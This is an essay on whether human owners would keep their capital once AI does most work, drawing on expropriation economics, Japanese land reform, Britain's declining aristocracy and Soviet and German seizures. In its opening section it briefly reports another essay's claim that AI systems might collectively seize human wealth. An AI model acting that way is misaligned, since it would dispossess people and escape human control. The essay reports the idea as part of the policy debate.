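# Who keeps the wealth when machines do the work: the security of human ownership of AI capital

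## What protects wealth from being taken

Economists and political scientists have long studied when governments and invaders take owners' property. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now disagree about whether the people who own the machines would keep them if machines produced most of an economy's output and human work had little value. Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, expects human owners to stay fairly safe even after nobody needs their labour. *Dos Capital*, an essay on the same dispute, is doubtful in every case. It argues that the economy will run badly if AI systems cannot own property, and that AI systems will end up with all the capital if they can. It adds that if humans lose their wealth too slowly, AI systems may at some point act together to take it.

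Capital means the assets that produce goods and services, such as land, factories, data centres and software, and the financial claims on those assets. The labour share is the part of national income that pays for human work, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners. Trammell writes in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the capital share in the developed world has historically moved between 20 and 40 per cent, and attributes this stability to capital's need for workers. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so accumulating capital lowers the return on it and raises wages. If robots could work without people, Trammell argues, this would no longer hold and the capital share would climb towards 100 per cent. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) arrives at the same limit, where differences in income come from differences in who owns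 capital. An owner who loses a factory today can still look for a job, but in that economy would have nothing to fall back on, so secure ownership would matter much more than it does now.

### Title, control and relative share

A compulsory transfer is any transfer of wealth that the owner cannot refuse, from a tax to confiscation. The term is neutral, since many such transfers are lawful. *Expropriation* (2013), from the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, describes a sovereign right of states to take property if they meet certain conditions. For foreign investments, *"Indirect Expropriation" and the "Right to Regulate" in International Investment Law* (Yannaca-Small, 2004) lists these conditions as a public purpose, a basis in law, no discrimination and compensation. A seizure is a compulsory transfer of an asset itself, or of control over it, without full payment. Forcing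 a factory owner to sell to the government at full price is therefore a compulsory transfer but not a seizure.

Owners can lose their wealth in three ways, which the law treats very differently. The simplest is loss of title. When a government nationalises a mine, for example, it replaces the owner's name in the register with its own and owes compensation under international law.

An owner can also keep legal title but lose control. Lawyers call it indirect or creeping expropriation when a state interferes with the use of property or the enjoyment of its benefits but leaves legal ownership intact. Yannaca-Small finds no settled line between such interference and ordinary regulation. Taxes, licences and quotas are permitted in principle, though special facts can alter a case. She also cites the jurist Yves Nouvel's observation that a state gains what the owner loses when it takes title, whereas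 interference with control can reduce private wealth without adding to public wealth. The legal texts deal with governments, but the same loss could occur without government involvement if shareholders held every share in a company whose AI systems they could no longer overrule.

The third loss is dilution, in which an owner's share of total wealth falls although nobody has taken anything the owner holds. Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, gives the example of the landed aristocracy, which lost relative power once industry changed what counted as capital. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a modern version in Britain. A foreign AI company collects fees from British users, spends them on British shares, and ends up with roughly 70 per cent of the country's capital stock. If a levy on AI services slows its purchases, it ends up with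 about 50 per cent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. But every sale in the model is voluntary, so a rule against seizure would not prevent the dilution. The protections covered in the rest of this discussion guard against the loss of title and control, and an owner could have all of them and still hold a shrinking share of total wealth.

### The taker's calculation

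Economists usually treat expropriation as a choice that a government makes by weighing gains against costs. The classic model comes from Eaton and Gersovitz (1982), in *A Theory of Expropriation and Deviations From Perfect Capital Mobility*. A country produces output from labour (L), capital (K) and management (H). Foreigners bring in capital and managers. The government can take the plant, the equipment and the stock, but it cannot take the managers, who go home with their technical knowledge and their access to overseas markets. Write h for the managers the country has of its own, Y for national income if it leaves the foreigners alone, and P for any further penalty. The government gains by taking the plant when

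F(K, h, L) − P > Y

where F gives the output that the three inputs yield. Everything turns on how much the plant can produce with h in place of H. At one extreme, suppose that production is impossible without managers and that the country has none. Output after the taking is then zero, and the investors are perfectly safe. As h grows, taking becomes more attractive, and foreigners respond by investing less.

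The algebra does not require managers to be human. In this model, an AI system that can run a plant for whoever holds it would act like a large supply of local managers and remove what kept the investor safe. Eaton and Gersovitz did not draw that conclusion in 1982, but it follows from their model if the variable for managers includes AI systems.

A simpler piece of bookkeeping makes it possible to compare assets as different as a field and a computer file:

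gain = (surviving share × value) − cost of taking − later losses

The surviving share is the fraction of an asset's value that remains after someone else takes it. The cost of taking is what the taker spends on soldiers, lawyers and administrators. Later losses come from retaliation and lost future investment. Cole and English stress the lost investment in their work on when investment contracts hold without an outside enforcer. Later losses should also include forgone taxes, since the real alternative for most governments is to leave the firm alone and tax its profits. Shotts (2015) builds his model of political risk around that choice.

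This example uses invented numbers, only to show how the terms interact. Three assets are each worth 100 to their owners. The cost of taking and the later losses are the same for all three, so any difference in the result comes from the surviving share.

| Asset | Value | Surviving share | Cost of taking | Later losses | Gain to the taker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | 100 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
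| Consulting firm whose staff leave | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 20 | −20 |
| Automated data centre | 100 | 0.8 | 10 | 20 | 50 |

With these costs, taking is profitable whenever more than 30 per cent of the value survives. The farm's soil remains when the farmer leaves. The consulting firm is nearly all human-held network, meaning the staff, suppliers, customers and know-how that give a firm most of its value and can withdraw from it. If they withdraw, the taker is left with desks and a lease. The data centre is like the farm in this respect, because its chips will run for anyone who has the access codes and can pay for electricity.

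That result is fragile, however. If the chip makers refuse to supply spare parts and the surviving share drops to 0.4, the gain falls from 50 to 10. If the owner can disable the machines remotely and the surviving share drops to 0.05, the taker loses 25. If the surviving share stays at 0.8 but other companies cancel building plans, raising later losses to 75, the taker loses 5. An automated asset is therefore an easy target only when these other defences also fail.

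Two things make this calculation unreliable in practice. The taker may value the asset differently from its owner, as an army might with a computing centre. A government that expects to leave office soon will also care little about later losses, a possibility Eaton and Gersovitz allow for when they leave future investment out of their basic model.

Their model also implies that a lack of past expropriation is weak evidence that property is safe. If everybody could foresee everything, no government in the model would ever expropriate, because investors would stop just short of the amount that made taking worthwhile. The threat would still reduce investment, and some factories would never be built. Actual expropriation has also been substantial. Eaton and Gersovitz cite an estimate that poorer countries took, without compensation, about a fifth of the value of the foreign investment they held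 or received between 1956 and 1972.

### Four protections

Four things can make taking an asset a net loss for the taker. The asset may lose its value when someone takes it. The owner may be able to move, withhold or destroy it. Other owners may fear that they are next and stop investing. Or the owner may have enough political or military power to make the attempt too difficult or dangerous. Only some of these protections depend on the economy's need for human work.

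The best account of how wealth loses value when it is seized comes from the study of war. Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, explains why an invader would gain less from an economy built on knowledge than from one built on farms and heavy industry. An army can ship home grain, machine tools and a few scientists, but not a whole skilled workforce, and many advanced machines lose much of their use without the workers who run and service them. Skilled workers are also hard to supervise. A guard can see whether a labourer is digging but can hardly tell whether an engineer is idling or working on a hard problem, and the closer the guard watches, the fewer new ideas the engineer is likely to have. Investors will not put money into risky new products under a ruler who is free to take the profits. Finally, production is spread across countries,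 so a captured factory may make only the gearbox of a car whose engine comes from elsewhere.

Brooks offers these as deductions and grants that none is decisive alone. He is arguing against Peter Liberman, who held that a sufficiently ruthless conqueror can extract wealth from an industrial society. Much of Brooks's list consists of people. Skill, effort and invention protect a firm because a taker cannot seize them from the people who have them. If software on the premises has the same abilities, a taker can seize it, and that part of the protection is lost. The gearbox problem remains, because a data centre that depends on foreign chips is worth less to its captor whether humans or robots make the chips. Automation therefore weakens the first protection to a degree that depends on how widely the supply chain is spread.

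People have long protected wealth by moving it, and electronic transfers have made this easier. Brooks reports that when Iraqi forces occupied Kuwait in 1990, they searched the capital's bank computers and found that the cash had already been wired abroad. People can flee too, though he doubts that many would get past a conqueror who closes the borders quickly. Another defence is to withhold something others need, as workers do when they strike, but a strike loses its force when nobody needs the labour. Trammell and Ho (2026) describe a possible substitute in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay on the distribution of wealth after AI can do all human work. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment fitted with a kill switch, a device that lets the owner direct the equipment, shut it down or destroy it. They offer this as an extreme case to illustrate the idea of control, and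 they admit that a badly designed scheme would endanger critical infrastructure.

A kill switch does not depend on human work, but it has a weakness that Eaton and Gersovitz identified in a different setting. Once the taker has the asset, the former owner gets nothing back by punishing the theft, so the threat deters only if the taker believes the owner will carry it out anyway. In Eaton and Gersovitz's model, investors need a reputation for doing so. Large firms that invest in many countries can build that reputation, but it is harder to see how a private citizen could with one switch, used at most once in a lifetime.

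Assadi relies most on the fear that seizing one group's property would cause among other owners. His example is Alaska, whose total wealth, excluding federal property, he puts at roughly $1 trillion. The other forty-nine states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. He gives some weight to fellow feeling, but thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would look safe afterwards, and people would stop working and investing. This is a plausible account of Alaska, but Assadi does not show that fear matters more than habit or affection, and the example is consistent with all three. Foreign investment has been less safe. Governments took a fifth of it in the period Eaton and Gersovitz mention, and a government can single out foreigners while reassuring everyone else.

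Assadi claims that this protection survives the end of human work, even when humans do nothing but collect returns. The claim needs a further condition, because frightened owners impose a loss on the taker only if they would otherwise supply something the taker wants. While humans decide where most investment goes, a taker who alarms them stands to lose that investment. If AI systems instead make those decisions or own the assets, the protection depends on whether those systems would see an attack on human owners as a threat to themselves, regardless of whether humans still work.

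Political and military power protects wealth by exposing whoever takes it to penalties. Voters can punish a government, courts can order it to pay compensation, and an investor's home country can retaliate. Eaton and Gersovitz find that a heavier penalty can leave the host country better off, because foreigners who trust the penalty will invest more there. These protections do not legally depend on people working, since a retired person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. Whether they depend on it in practice is disputed. On one view, ordinary people gained political power when states and firms came to need their labour, and would lose it if that need ended.

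It is easier to put bounds on machines' current share of production than to measure it. Capital's share of income is a poor guide by itself, because it counts a rented warehouse as well as a robot, but a range of 20 to 40 per cent means that most income in the developed world has gone to people for their work. Trammell adds that inventors still aim mostly to save labour, which would make little sense if labour were plentiful relative to need. He also cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which finds that capital does not easily replace workers, at least in the United States. The studies in that review end in 2017, so they cannot show what AI has changed since. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (September 2026) still models partial automation and a fully transformed economy as separate scenarios. An economy in which machines produce most output remains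 a forecast, and most firms still have a network held by people, which anyone who seized the firm would have to keep.

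## Land: taken by reform, overtaken by industry

Farmland is the easiest kind of wealth to take. An owner can wire cash abroad overnight but cannot move a field. A landlord may put a relative's name on the deeds, but anyone can still measure the plot. Neighbours know roughly what it yields, so a taker can estimate its value and how much rent or tax it will bear. On a rented farm, the tenants who plough and harvest stay when the landlord goes. They have most of the skill the farm needs, so much of its value survives a change of owner.

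Landowners have lost their position in two ways. In Japan, the government took their land after 1945. In Britain, most aristocrats kept legal title until they chose to sell, but they still fell from the top of the economy because new wealth was growing elsewhere.

### Why immobile wealth invites redistribution

The political scientist Carles Boix explains in *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003) why the owners of immobile wealth fear elections. The typical voter is poorer than the average citizen, and so gains when a government taxes all incomes at one rate and shares out the proceeds equally. Voters settle for a lower rate if a high one would drive capital abroad, because they would lose revenue and perhaps jobs, but landowners cannot threaten to move their land.

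A much simplified version of the argument shows how far mobility matters. Suppose that an asset earns 100 a year and the government taxes those earnings at rate t. A share mt of the asset then leaves the country, where m measures how easily it can move. The government collects

revenue = 100 × t × (1 − mt)

which peaks at t = 1/(2m), as long as that is no more than 1. For a very mobile asset with m = 2, the rate that raises most is 25 per cent, and it brings in 12.5. With m = 1 the rate is 50 per cent and brings in 25. For land m is zero, and revenue keeps rising until the tax takes everything. A real government would stop sooner, since an owner who keeps nothing has no reason to repair the drains.

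Owners who expect such a tax will try to keep the poor from voting if repression costs them less than the tax. Boix concludes that democracy has the best chance where incomes are fairly equal or capital can move. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson reach a similar result in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), and add that landowners lose less from repression than industrialists do. Street fighting can wreck a factory and scatter its staff and customers, but it leaves fields mostly intact. Industrialists therefore give way sooner, because they have less to fear from the vote and would lose more by fighting it.

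The argument is less convincing about who takes the land. Michael Albertus, in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), finds that autocracies have redistributed more land than democracies. A dictator who does not depend on landowners may take their estates to win over the peasants or to break a rival elite. Keeping the poor from voting does not protect landowners from such a ruler, and they are safe only while they have influence over whoever rules. Japan's landlords lost that influence when a foreign army occupied the country.

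### Japan: compulsory purchase at a vanishing price

Before the war, tenants farmed a little under half of Japan's agricultural land, and rents commonly took 50 to 60 per cent of the crop. According to Kawano's *Economic Significance of the Land Reform in Japan*, few tenants had a written contract and most had no agreed term. Landlords let their land in parcels of about an eighth of an acre, and competition for each parcel pushed the rent up until farming it left no profit.

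General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the Allied occupation, ordered the change in a memorandum of 9 December 1945. He told the government to give those who tilled the soil "a more equal opportunity to enjoy the fruits of their labor" (quoted in Williamson, *Land Reform in Japan*, 1951). Japan's parliament passed the main law in October 1946. *A Taste of Communists' Own Medicine* (Chiang, Fan and Hsu, 2025) traces much of the American motive to the Cold War. Communists in Russia and China had won over poor peasants by promising them land, and American officials wanted to make the offer first.

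Under the law, the government bought all the rented land of absentee landlords. It also bought whatever landlords who lived in the village let out above a limit of about one hectare (2.5 acres) in most of the country. It then sold the land to the tenants already working it. Each village had a commission, whose members included five elected tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers, to decide which plots had to be sold. Most of the transfers took place in 1948 and 1949. About 38 per cent of the country's farmland changed hands, and the share of farmland worked by tenants fell from 45.9 per cent to about 10 per cent.

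The law compensated landlords for a rice field at forty times its 1945 rent, an average of 760 yen for a tenth of a chō (about a quarter of an acre). Inflation then destroyed the value of the payment. Dividing 760 yen by the rice prices Kawano gives for the period shows how much rice the money could buy, measured in koku of about five bushels each.

| Rice price | Yen per koku | Rice that 760 yen would buy |
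|---|---|---|
| Price paid to landlords, the basis of the formula | 55 | 13.8 koku |
| Price paid to growers at the same time | 150 | 5.1 koku |
| Price paid to growers in 1947 | 1,750 | 0.4 koku |

By 1947 a Japanese tenant could buy a field for about half his former annual rent. According to Ouchi's *The Japanese Land Reform*, by 1950 the price had dropped to about 5 per cent of a single year's crop, and the government's 24-year instalment plan for buyers was pointless. Landlords received bonds that, thirty years later, were worth a few cartons of cigarettes per acre, according to the Association for Asian Studies' *Debating the Allied Occupation of Japan*.

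The price formula for the land stayed the same while other prices rose, so what began as a compulsory purchase became, in effect, a seizure. Landlords sued, and in the 1950s the Supreme Court held that the reform was constitutional. A right to compensation therefore gives an owner little protection if the government can fix the sum in money and let prices rise before it pays.

The land kept almost all its value through the transfer. Kawano compares farms of similar size before and after the reform, in constant prices. In the mid-1930s an average household's gross farm income was 1,138 yen if it owned its land and 1,063 yen if it rented. In the early 1950s, when nearly all such households were owners, it was 1,093 yen. Former tenants had about 43 per cent more to spend per head than tenants before the war, which Kawano attributes mainly to the rent they no longer paid. The war and recovery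 came between the two periods, so the comparison cannot isolate the reform's effect. Still, there is no sign that the farms needed their landlords to keep producing.

Researchers disagree about how the reform affected growth. Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, finds that the new owners took up cheap farm machinery more readily when it became available, that farm incomes rose and that more of the farmers' children moved to the cities. Ramseyer, a legal scholar, claims in *The Fable of Land Reform* that productivity grew most slowly where the most land had changed hands. He argues that a lease was a form of credit, which a local landlord could provide because he knew his tenants and could evict those who failed to pay, whereas a bank knew less and needed more paperwork. Kawano, who saw no clear gain in productivity by 1954, blames controls on rents and land sales for keeping land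 and labour in less productive uses. Kawagoe (1999), in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, doubts that the reform explains the post-war growth, and suggests that it came from better technical knowledge and the return of scarce supplies such as fertiliser.

If Ramseyer is right, landlords supplied credit and local judgement that they could withdraw. Kawano notes that they also paid for most of the long-term improvements to rice fields. But losing these slows future growth without reducing the current year's harvest, so it is a small deterrent to a government with urgent political aims, as the occupation had.

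The reform helped the conservative parties win votes. Chiang and colleagues compare 6,408 villages, towns and cities, where an average of 49 per cent of households received land. Where the share was one standard deviation higher, the two main conservative parties won about 1.5 percentage points more of the vote in 1955, after allowing for how the area had voted in 1947. Using survey evidence from Taiwan, which carried out a similar reform in 1953, the researchers argue that people who had acquired land wanted political stability. They do not think that voters were thanking the conservatives for the reform, since the Socialist Party had also backed it and led the government during part of it.

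The Japanese reform counts against Assadi's argument that seizing one group's property frightens all other owners. It had a clear limit of about a hectare, and it turned millions of people into owners with good reason to defend the new arrangement. Seizing property can therefore create more security than fear if the limit is set in the right place. Taking property from a few large owners of AI companies might be popular for the same reason, if the proceeds went to most of the population.

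Landowners fared better in the Philippines, India and South Vietnam, where governments carried out their reforms only in part. Chiang and colleagues point to the landlords' close connections with politicians. In Taiwan, by contrast, the ruling party had just fled from the mainland and owed the island's landlords nothing. Land was as immobile in the Philippines as in Taiwan, so physical differences cannot account for the outcomes, and political influence is the likelier explanation.

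Ouchi also records that a few of the Japanese landlords fell into outright poverty, while those who owned forests, which the reform exempted, or had money in other businesses kept something to live on. Many landlords and their children were well educated, an advantage the reform could not redistribute, and they found professional work or posts in village offices and farm co-operatives.

### Britain: title kept, place lost

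Britain's landed families began from a stronger position than Japan's. An official survey in the 1870s, the Return of Owners of Land, showed how concentrated ownership was. David Cannadine estimates in *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990) that fewer than 5,000 people owned about three-quarters of the British Isles. The same families dominated the House of Lords and supplied much of the Commons and the cabinet. In *Men of Property* (1981), W. D. Rubinstein found from probate records that, even after a century of industry, landowners made up more than half of the very richest men in Britain until about 1880.

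Their income then fell. Railways opened up the American prairies, and steamships carried the grain to Europe cheaply. Eight bushels of wheat sold for about 57 shillings in Britain in 1877 and for under 23 shillings in 1894. Farm rents dropped by roughly a quarter on average, and further in the wheat-growing east. France and Germany protected their farmers with tariffs, but Britain kept free trade because its mostly urban electorate wanted cheap bread. Nobody had taken away the landowners' title, but railways and steamships had exposed them to competition from a great deal more land.

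Taxes made the decline steeper but cannot have started it. Rents had already been falling for more than fifteen years when Parliament introduced a general estate duty, a tax on what people leave when they die, in 1894. The top rate was then 8 per cent, which a prudent family could pay out of income or by borrowing. It rose to 40 per cent for the largest estates by 1919 and 80 per cent by 1949. This compulsory transfer hit landed families hard because they had little cash and often had to sell land to pay.

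Many landowners sold after the First World War. Contemporaries claimed that a quarter of England changed hands in about four years, and historians repeated the figure for decades. John Beckett and Michael Turner, who re-examined the evidence in 2007, think the true amount was much smaller. The rise in owner-occupation is easier to document. Owner-occupiers held about a tenth of the farmland in England and Wales before the war and more than a third by 1927. Many of the buyers were sitting tenants, as in Japan, but they paid the market price, and those who bought at the peak in 1919 and 1920 suffered when farm prices collapsed soon afterwards. The sellers received money they could invest elsewhere.

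In Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, the state played a larger role. It lent tenants the money to buy their farms and, under an act of 1903, paid landlords a 12 per cent bonus for selling. A government facing rural unrest can buy owners out on good terms if they still have allies in the legislature. Japan's landlords, who faced an occupying army, received very little for their land.

### Could landowners have bought a share of everything new?

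Beren Millidge thinks the aristocracy should have been ideally placed to profit from industrialisation, because it needed enormous investment and aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled the political system. They still lost their lead within a century or two. He argues that humans who own everything at the start of an AI economy would be in a similar position and should expect a similar result, even if nobody breaks the law.

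One of his reasons is that capital changed form. Before industry, productive wealth mostly meant farmland, whose yield varied within a narrow and familiar range. Factories and railways were riskier, but they could earn far more, and their owners could keep expanding them. People who started with very little overtook families who had owned land for centuries. Advanced AI could likewise create assets that nobody owns today. Owning the old assets might even be a handicap, because switching is costly and the new ones are hard to understand.

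Millidge doubts that the obvious remedy, owning a little of everything as an index fund does by buying shares in every large listed company, can work during an economic upheaval. Most of the growth comes from new firms, which an index of existing firms leaves out. Buying into every start-up is impractical even now. The best new firms may also need little outside money. An early industrialist could borrow enough for one mill, reinvest the profits in a second and never sell a share. Founders of successful internet companies have kept large stakes for much the same reason. Whatever outsiders fail to buy goes to newcomers, and Millidge expects this loss to compound over time.

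British history supports only part of this. Landowners could invest in the new industries that needed outside money, but had much less access to those that did not. Many bought shares in railways, which needed far more money than any founder had and so sold shares to the public. Landowners also profited when the lines crossed their estates. A railway company needed an act of Parliament to force a sale, and because Parliament was full of landowners, the company usually paid well above the land's farm value, leaving the owner richer. Most cotton mills, by contrast, were private partnerships that grew out of their own profits, so even a rich landowner had no easy way to invest in them.

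Law and custom also discouraged the aristocracy from diversifying. Many families had tied up their estates in settlements that gave the current head of the family the income but little power to sell. Parliament loosened these rules only in 1882, after prices had begun to fall. Land also brought status and political influence, so a family might keep it even when shares paid better. Modern investors can sell a fund in seconds without losing status. Part of the aristocracy's failure to diversify was therefore particular to its time, which somewhat weakens the parallel with AI.

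Moving wealth from land into industry did not guarantee success either. The seventh Duke of Devonshire chose the right kind of asset for the age, but he concentrated a large part of his fortune in the docks, steelworks and shipyard of one town, Barrow-in-Furness, and for years it earned very poor returns.

Millidge's parallel may also fail because AI systems, unlike the industrialists, might not be independent or able to keep what they earn. If developers solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their owners want, the owners would be like aristocrats who began the Industrial Revolution with a loyal workforce of brilliant engineers and managers who handed over every profit. They would have no trouble entering new industries, because their own systems would found the new firms. Millidge's argument depends on some AI systems being able to earn and keep property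 for themselves, so he recommends preventing autonomous AI populations that can do this.

### Rich heirs and a shrinking share

A fair test of the parallel has to follow the descendants of the rich whether or not they stayed rich. Critics of the parallel cite the many noble families that remain wealthy. The Grosvenors, for example, who hold the dukedom of Westminster, owned fields that became Mayfair and Belgravia, and they are still among the richest families in Britain. Such examples leave out the families that lost their wealth. Russian nobles lost their estates to the Soviet state, and the British families that sold up and sank into the middle class no longer attract notice.

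In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012* (2015), Gregory Clark and Neil Cummins used rare surnames to connect nearly 19,000 people across five generations and compared the wealth they left at death. Wealth lasted much longer than studies of parents and children had suggested. Roughly 0.7 of a family's advantage, measured on a logarithmic scale, passed to each generation. At that rate, a family with 100 times the average wealth would still have about three times the average four generations later (0.7 to the fourth power is 0.24, and 100 to the power 0.24 is about 3). If only 0.4 of the advantage passed on, the descendants would be about one-eighth richer than average.

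The heirs of the Victorian rich were still better off than other people, as the critics say, but they had lost most of their lead, as Millidge would expect. The study uses surnames to trace wealthy families in general, including merchants and manufacturers, so it does not measure how landowners in particular fared.

A landowning family can stay comfortable while landowners as a class lose control of the economy. In a hypothetical economy, landowners hold 60 per cent of all wealth, and their holdings grow by 0.5 per cent a year while total wealth grows by 2 per cent. After a century they are about 65 per cent richer but hold only about 14 per cent of the total. If political influence follows share of wealth, they have lost most of their influence even though their wealth grew every year. In Britain, landowners also lost some influence by statute, when the Parliament Act of 1911 ended the Lords'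 power to block most laws outright.

This history supports Millidge's claim about relative power fairly well. Britain's landowners owned the main asset of one age and dominated Parliament, but this did not secure them a lasting share of the next age's wealth. The history does not show that such a loss is inevitable, since they could have invested in railways and other public companies earlier than most of them did.

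The parallel is more encouraging for living standards, but less reliable. Millidge observes that a moderately rich person today, with modern medicine and easy travel, probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. He thinks people in an AI economy could become far richer even as their share shrinks towards zero. Aristocrats did lose some comforts as rising wages made servants expensive, and families demolished hundreds of country houses they could no longer afford to staff. With cheap machine labour, future owners would avoid that loss.

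But the heirs of the aristocracy lived in a society that still needed people's work. Those whose rents no longer supported them could become lawyers or army officers, or marry into families with newer money, and economic growth raised what a salary could buy. Someone whose work nobody wants would have only the income from what they still owned and whatever the state chose to pay. Whether that would be enough depends on the price of land, food and energy, and the owners of a much larger machine economy might also be bidding for land and energy.

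## Industry seized with its workers: Soviet Russia and occupied Europe

Japanese tenants could grow rice without a landlord. A factory is harder to take over, because it needs people who can order coal, mend the machines and find customers, and they may leave or refuse to help. If they do, whoever seizes the firm loses most of what made it valuable. Two episodes test this claim. Russia's new government confiscated most of the country's productive property after 1917, and production collapsed. But after Germany occupied France in 1940, it obtained more than a third of French national income in each full year of the occupation.

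### The argument that conquest cannot pay

The British journalist Norman Angell made the best-known version of the case in 1910. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) recounts his argument that trade and other ties bound industrial economies so closely that any long war would soon bring collapse, starvation and revolution. The Russian banker I. S. Bliokh expected farming countries to hold out longest, since their people could feed themselves. The opposite happened in the First World War. By its second year, Germany, France and Britain were each devoting a third or more of national spending to the war. In countries with many peasant farmers, and in Russia above all, less and less food reached the towns, because factories had switched to munitions and farmers had little to buy.

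Later writers argued similarly that the people of an occupied industrial country are organised and nationalist, so a conqueror will spend more on controlling them than it can gain from their work. In the taker's bookkeeping, Angell's argument implies a lower surviving share, and the later one implies a higher cost of taking. Either could protect a firm whose value lies in a network held by people. Russia after 1917 looks at first like a clear case of a surviving share close to zero.

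### Russia, 1918–1921

Historians call the Bolsheviks' economic system during the civil war "war communism". The Bolsheviks first seized the estates of the aristocracy and the church. Much of this land ended up with peasant communities, so the new government gained some loyalty but no bread or revenue. In January 1918 it nationalised the banks, believing that the ledgers would show it how to run the economy and that the vaults held wealth it could spend at once. Harrison and Markevich call both beliefs illusions. The state took over foreign trade and the food trade in April and large-scale industry in June, and by November 1920 it claimed even workshops with one or two workers. It also requisitioned grain at far below market prices, under quotas that in theory left each household enough for food and seed.

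Taking a factory proved much easier than running it. Some workers expelled the owners and elected their own managers, after which discipline and output collapsed. Other owners fled, along with their agents. The Bolsheviks then created a central committee for each main class of product to tell the factories what to deliver and what supplies they would receive.

Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, reconstructed Russia's national income for these years from production records, including records for nine farm products and sixty industrial products. Their results below cover the territory that became the Soviet Union and are given as percentages of 1913 output.

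| Year | Large-scale industry | Small-scale industry | Agriculture | Transport | National income per head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 73 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 77 |
| 1918 | 31 | 74 | 61 | 21 | 47 |
| 1919 | 17 | 49 | 53 | 27 | 41 |
| 1920 | 17 | 44 | 50 | 17 | 41 |
| 1921 | 16 | 49 | 45 | 21 | 37 |
| 1922 | 22 | 54 | 54 | 27 | 43 |

Assadi uses this collapse as evidence of what happens when a state abolishes property. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, he says that industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent. The historians' figures for 1917 to 1921 are fairly close to his. Output fell by 78 per cent in large-scale industry and by 44 per cent in agriculture, though agriculture includes much besides grain. The falls since 1913 were larger, at 84 and 55 per cent, but part of that damage came from the world war, before the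 Bolsheviks had seized anything.

Assadi also estimates that urban wages fell by two-thirds. Harrison and Markevich report that money wages fell much further, to 4 per cent of their pre-war value. But by then factories were paying workers partly in goods, which the workers bartered for food, so Assadi's figure may be reasonable if it includes payment in kind. His estimate that Moscow and Petrograd together lost almost 60 per cent of their people is harder to check against national accounts. Hunger gave people a reason to leave. In the spring of 1919, an average worker in Petrograd ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day, about half the pre-war amount.

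The civil war alone seems unlikely to explain the collapse of Russian industry, because half of the fall in large-scale industrial output came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting. Output also fell most in the sectors that the state nationalised early. The output of large factories more than halved in 1918, while small workshops, which the state nationalised last, produced almost as much as in the year before.

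But that comparison exaggerates the effect of nationalisation. Large factories had grown on war orders, which ended when Russia left the world war. They also depended more than small industry did on the failing railways and on food for their workers. Germany had just seized Ukraine, which had supplied three-fifths of the grain that Russian regions sold to one another and abroad. In 1919 small industry collapsed too, although the state had not yet taken most of it.

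The countryside offers a better comparison, because some provinces saw fighting and others did not. Between 1917 and 1919 peasants cut the area they sowed by a fifth where there was fighting and by 12 per cent where there was none. In the grain provinces of the central black-earth region, rye yields fell by more than 30 per cent with fighting and by more than 20 per cent without it. If the quiet provinces show what would have happened everywhere without fighting, then fighting explains less than half of the decline in the provinces that saw it. Confiscation does not explain all of the rest, because the quiet provinces had also lost men and horses to the army and could no longer trade with the towns as before. But peasants who expected the state to take any surplus had no reason to grow one, whether or not an army was nearby.

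Markevich and Harrison conclude that confiscation and rule by decree did more harm than the fighting. In later work they are a little more cautious. They call these policies the likely first cause of the disruption and note that the subject still lacks a definitive study. Bad weather contributed to the famine of 1921, and they do not claim to separate its effect from that of the other causes. The evidence is good enough to reject civil war as the whole explanation, but not to estimate each cause's share.

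Assadi's lesson about property needs a further qualification, because a taker can rebuild a broken network without giving the old owners anything back. Besides changing the owners of the factories, the Bolsheviks drove out managers, banned private trade, took harvests and printed money until prices had risen some eighty-thousandfold. From March 1921, the New Economic Policy let peasants and small traders sell for profit again, but the state kept the large factories. Large-scale industry nevertheless passed its 1913 level in 1926–27. The wider recovery was slower, and income per head in 1928 was still slightly below its 1913 level and roughly a quarter below its pre-war trend.

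The losses did not deter the Bolsheviks. According to Harrison and Markevich, they tightened the system during 1920, as the fighting died down, and relented only after a naval mutiny at Kronstadt and a peasant revolt around Tambov raised the prospect of another civil war. They had won the first civil war despite ruined industry, largely by using and repairing weapons left over from the world war. A low surviving share does little to protect owners from a taker who mainly wants power. In Russia, armed revolts stopped the confiscation, but only after the owners had lost everything.

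### France, 1940–1944

German officials first looted France, then planned to strip it of most of its industry and return it to farming. They dropped that plan in early 1942, when the invasion of the Soviet Union had stalled and Germany needed production for a long war. By then they had a more orderly way of paying for what they took.

The armistice of June 1940 left a French government, based in Vichy, in charge of economic policy, although its laws needed German approval in the occupied zone. Germany charged this government 400 million francs a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. It reduced the charge to 300 million in May 1941 and raised it to 500 million in December 1942. The French central bank credited the money to a German account, and German buyers spent it on French goods. *How Occupied France Financed its own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck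 and White, 2006) opens with Pierre Arnoult's remark that the Germans had always paid correctly for what they took, using money they had stolen from the French. Germany had also fixed the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by half or more and made French goods cheap for German buyers.

Their draft sets the payments against French gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced in a year.

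| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 81.6 | 19.5 |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8 |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9 |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5 |
| 1944 | 206.3 | 27.9 |

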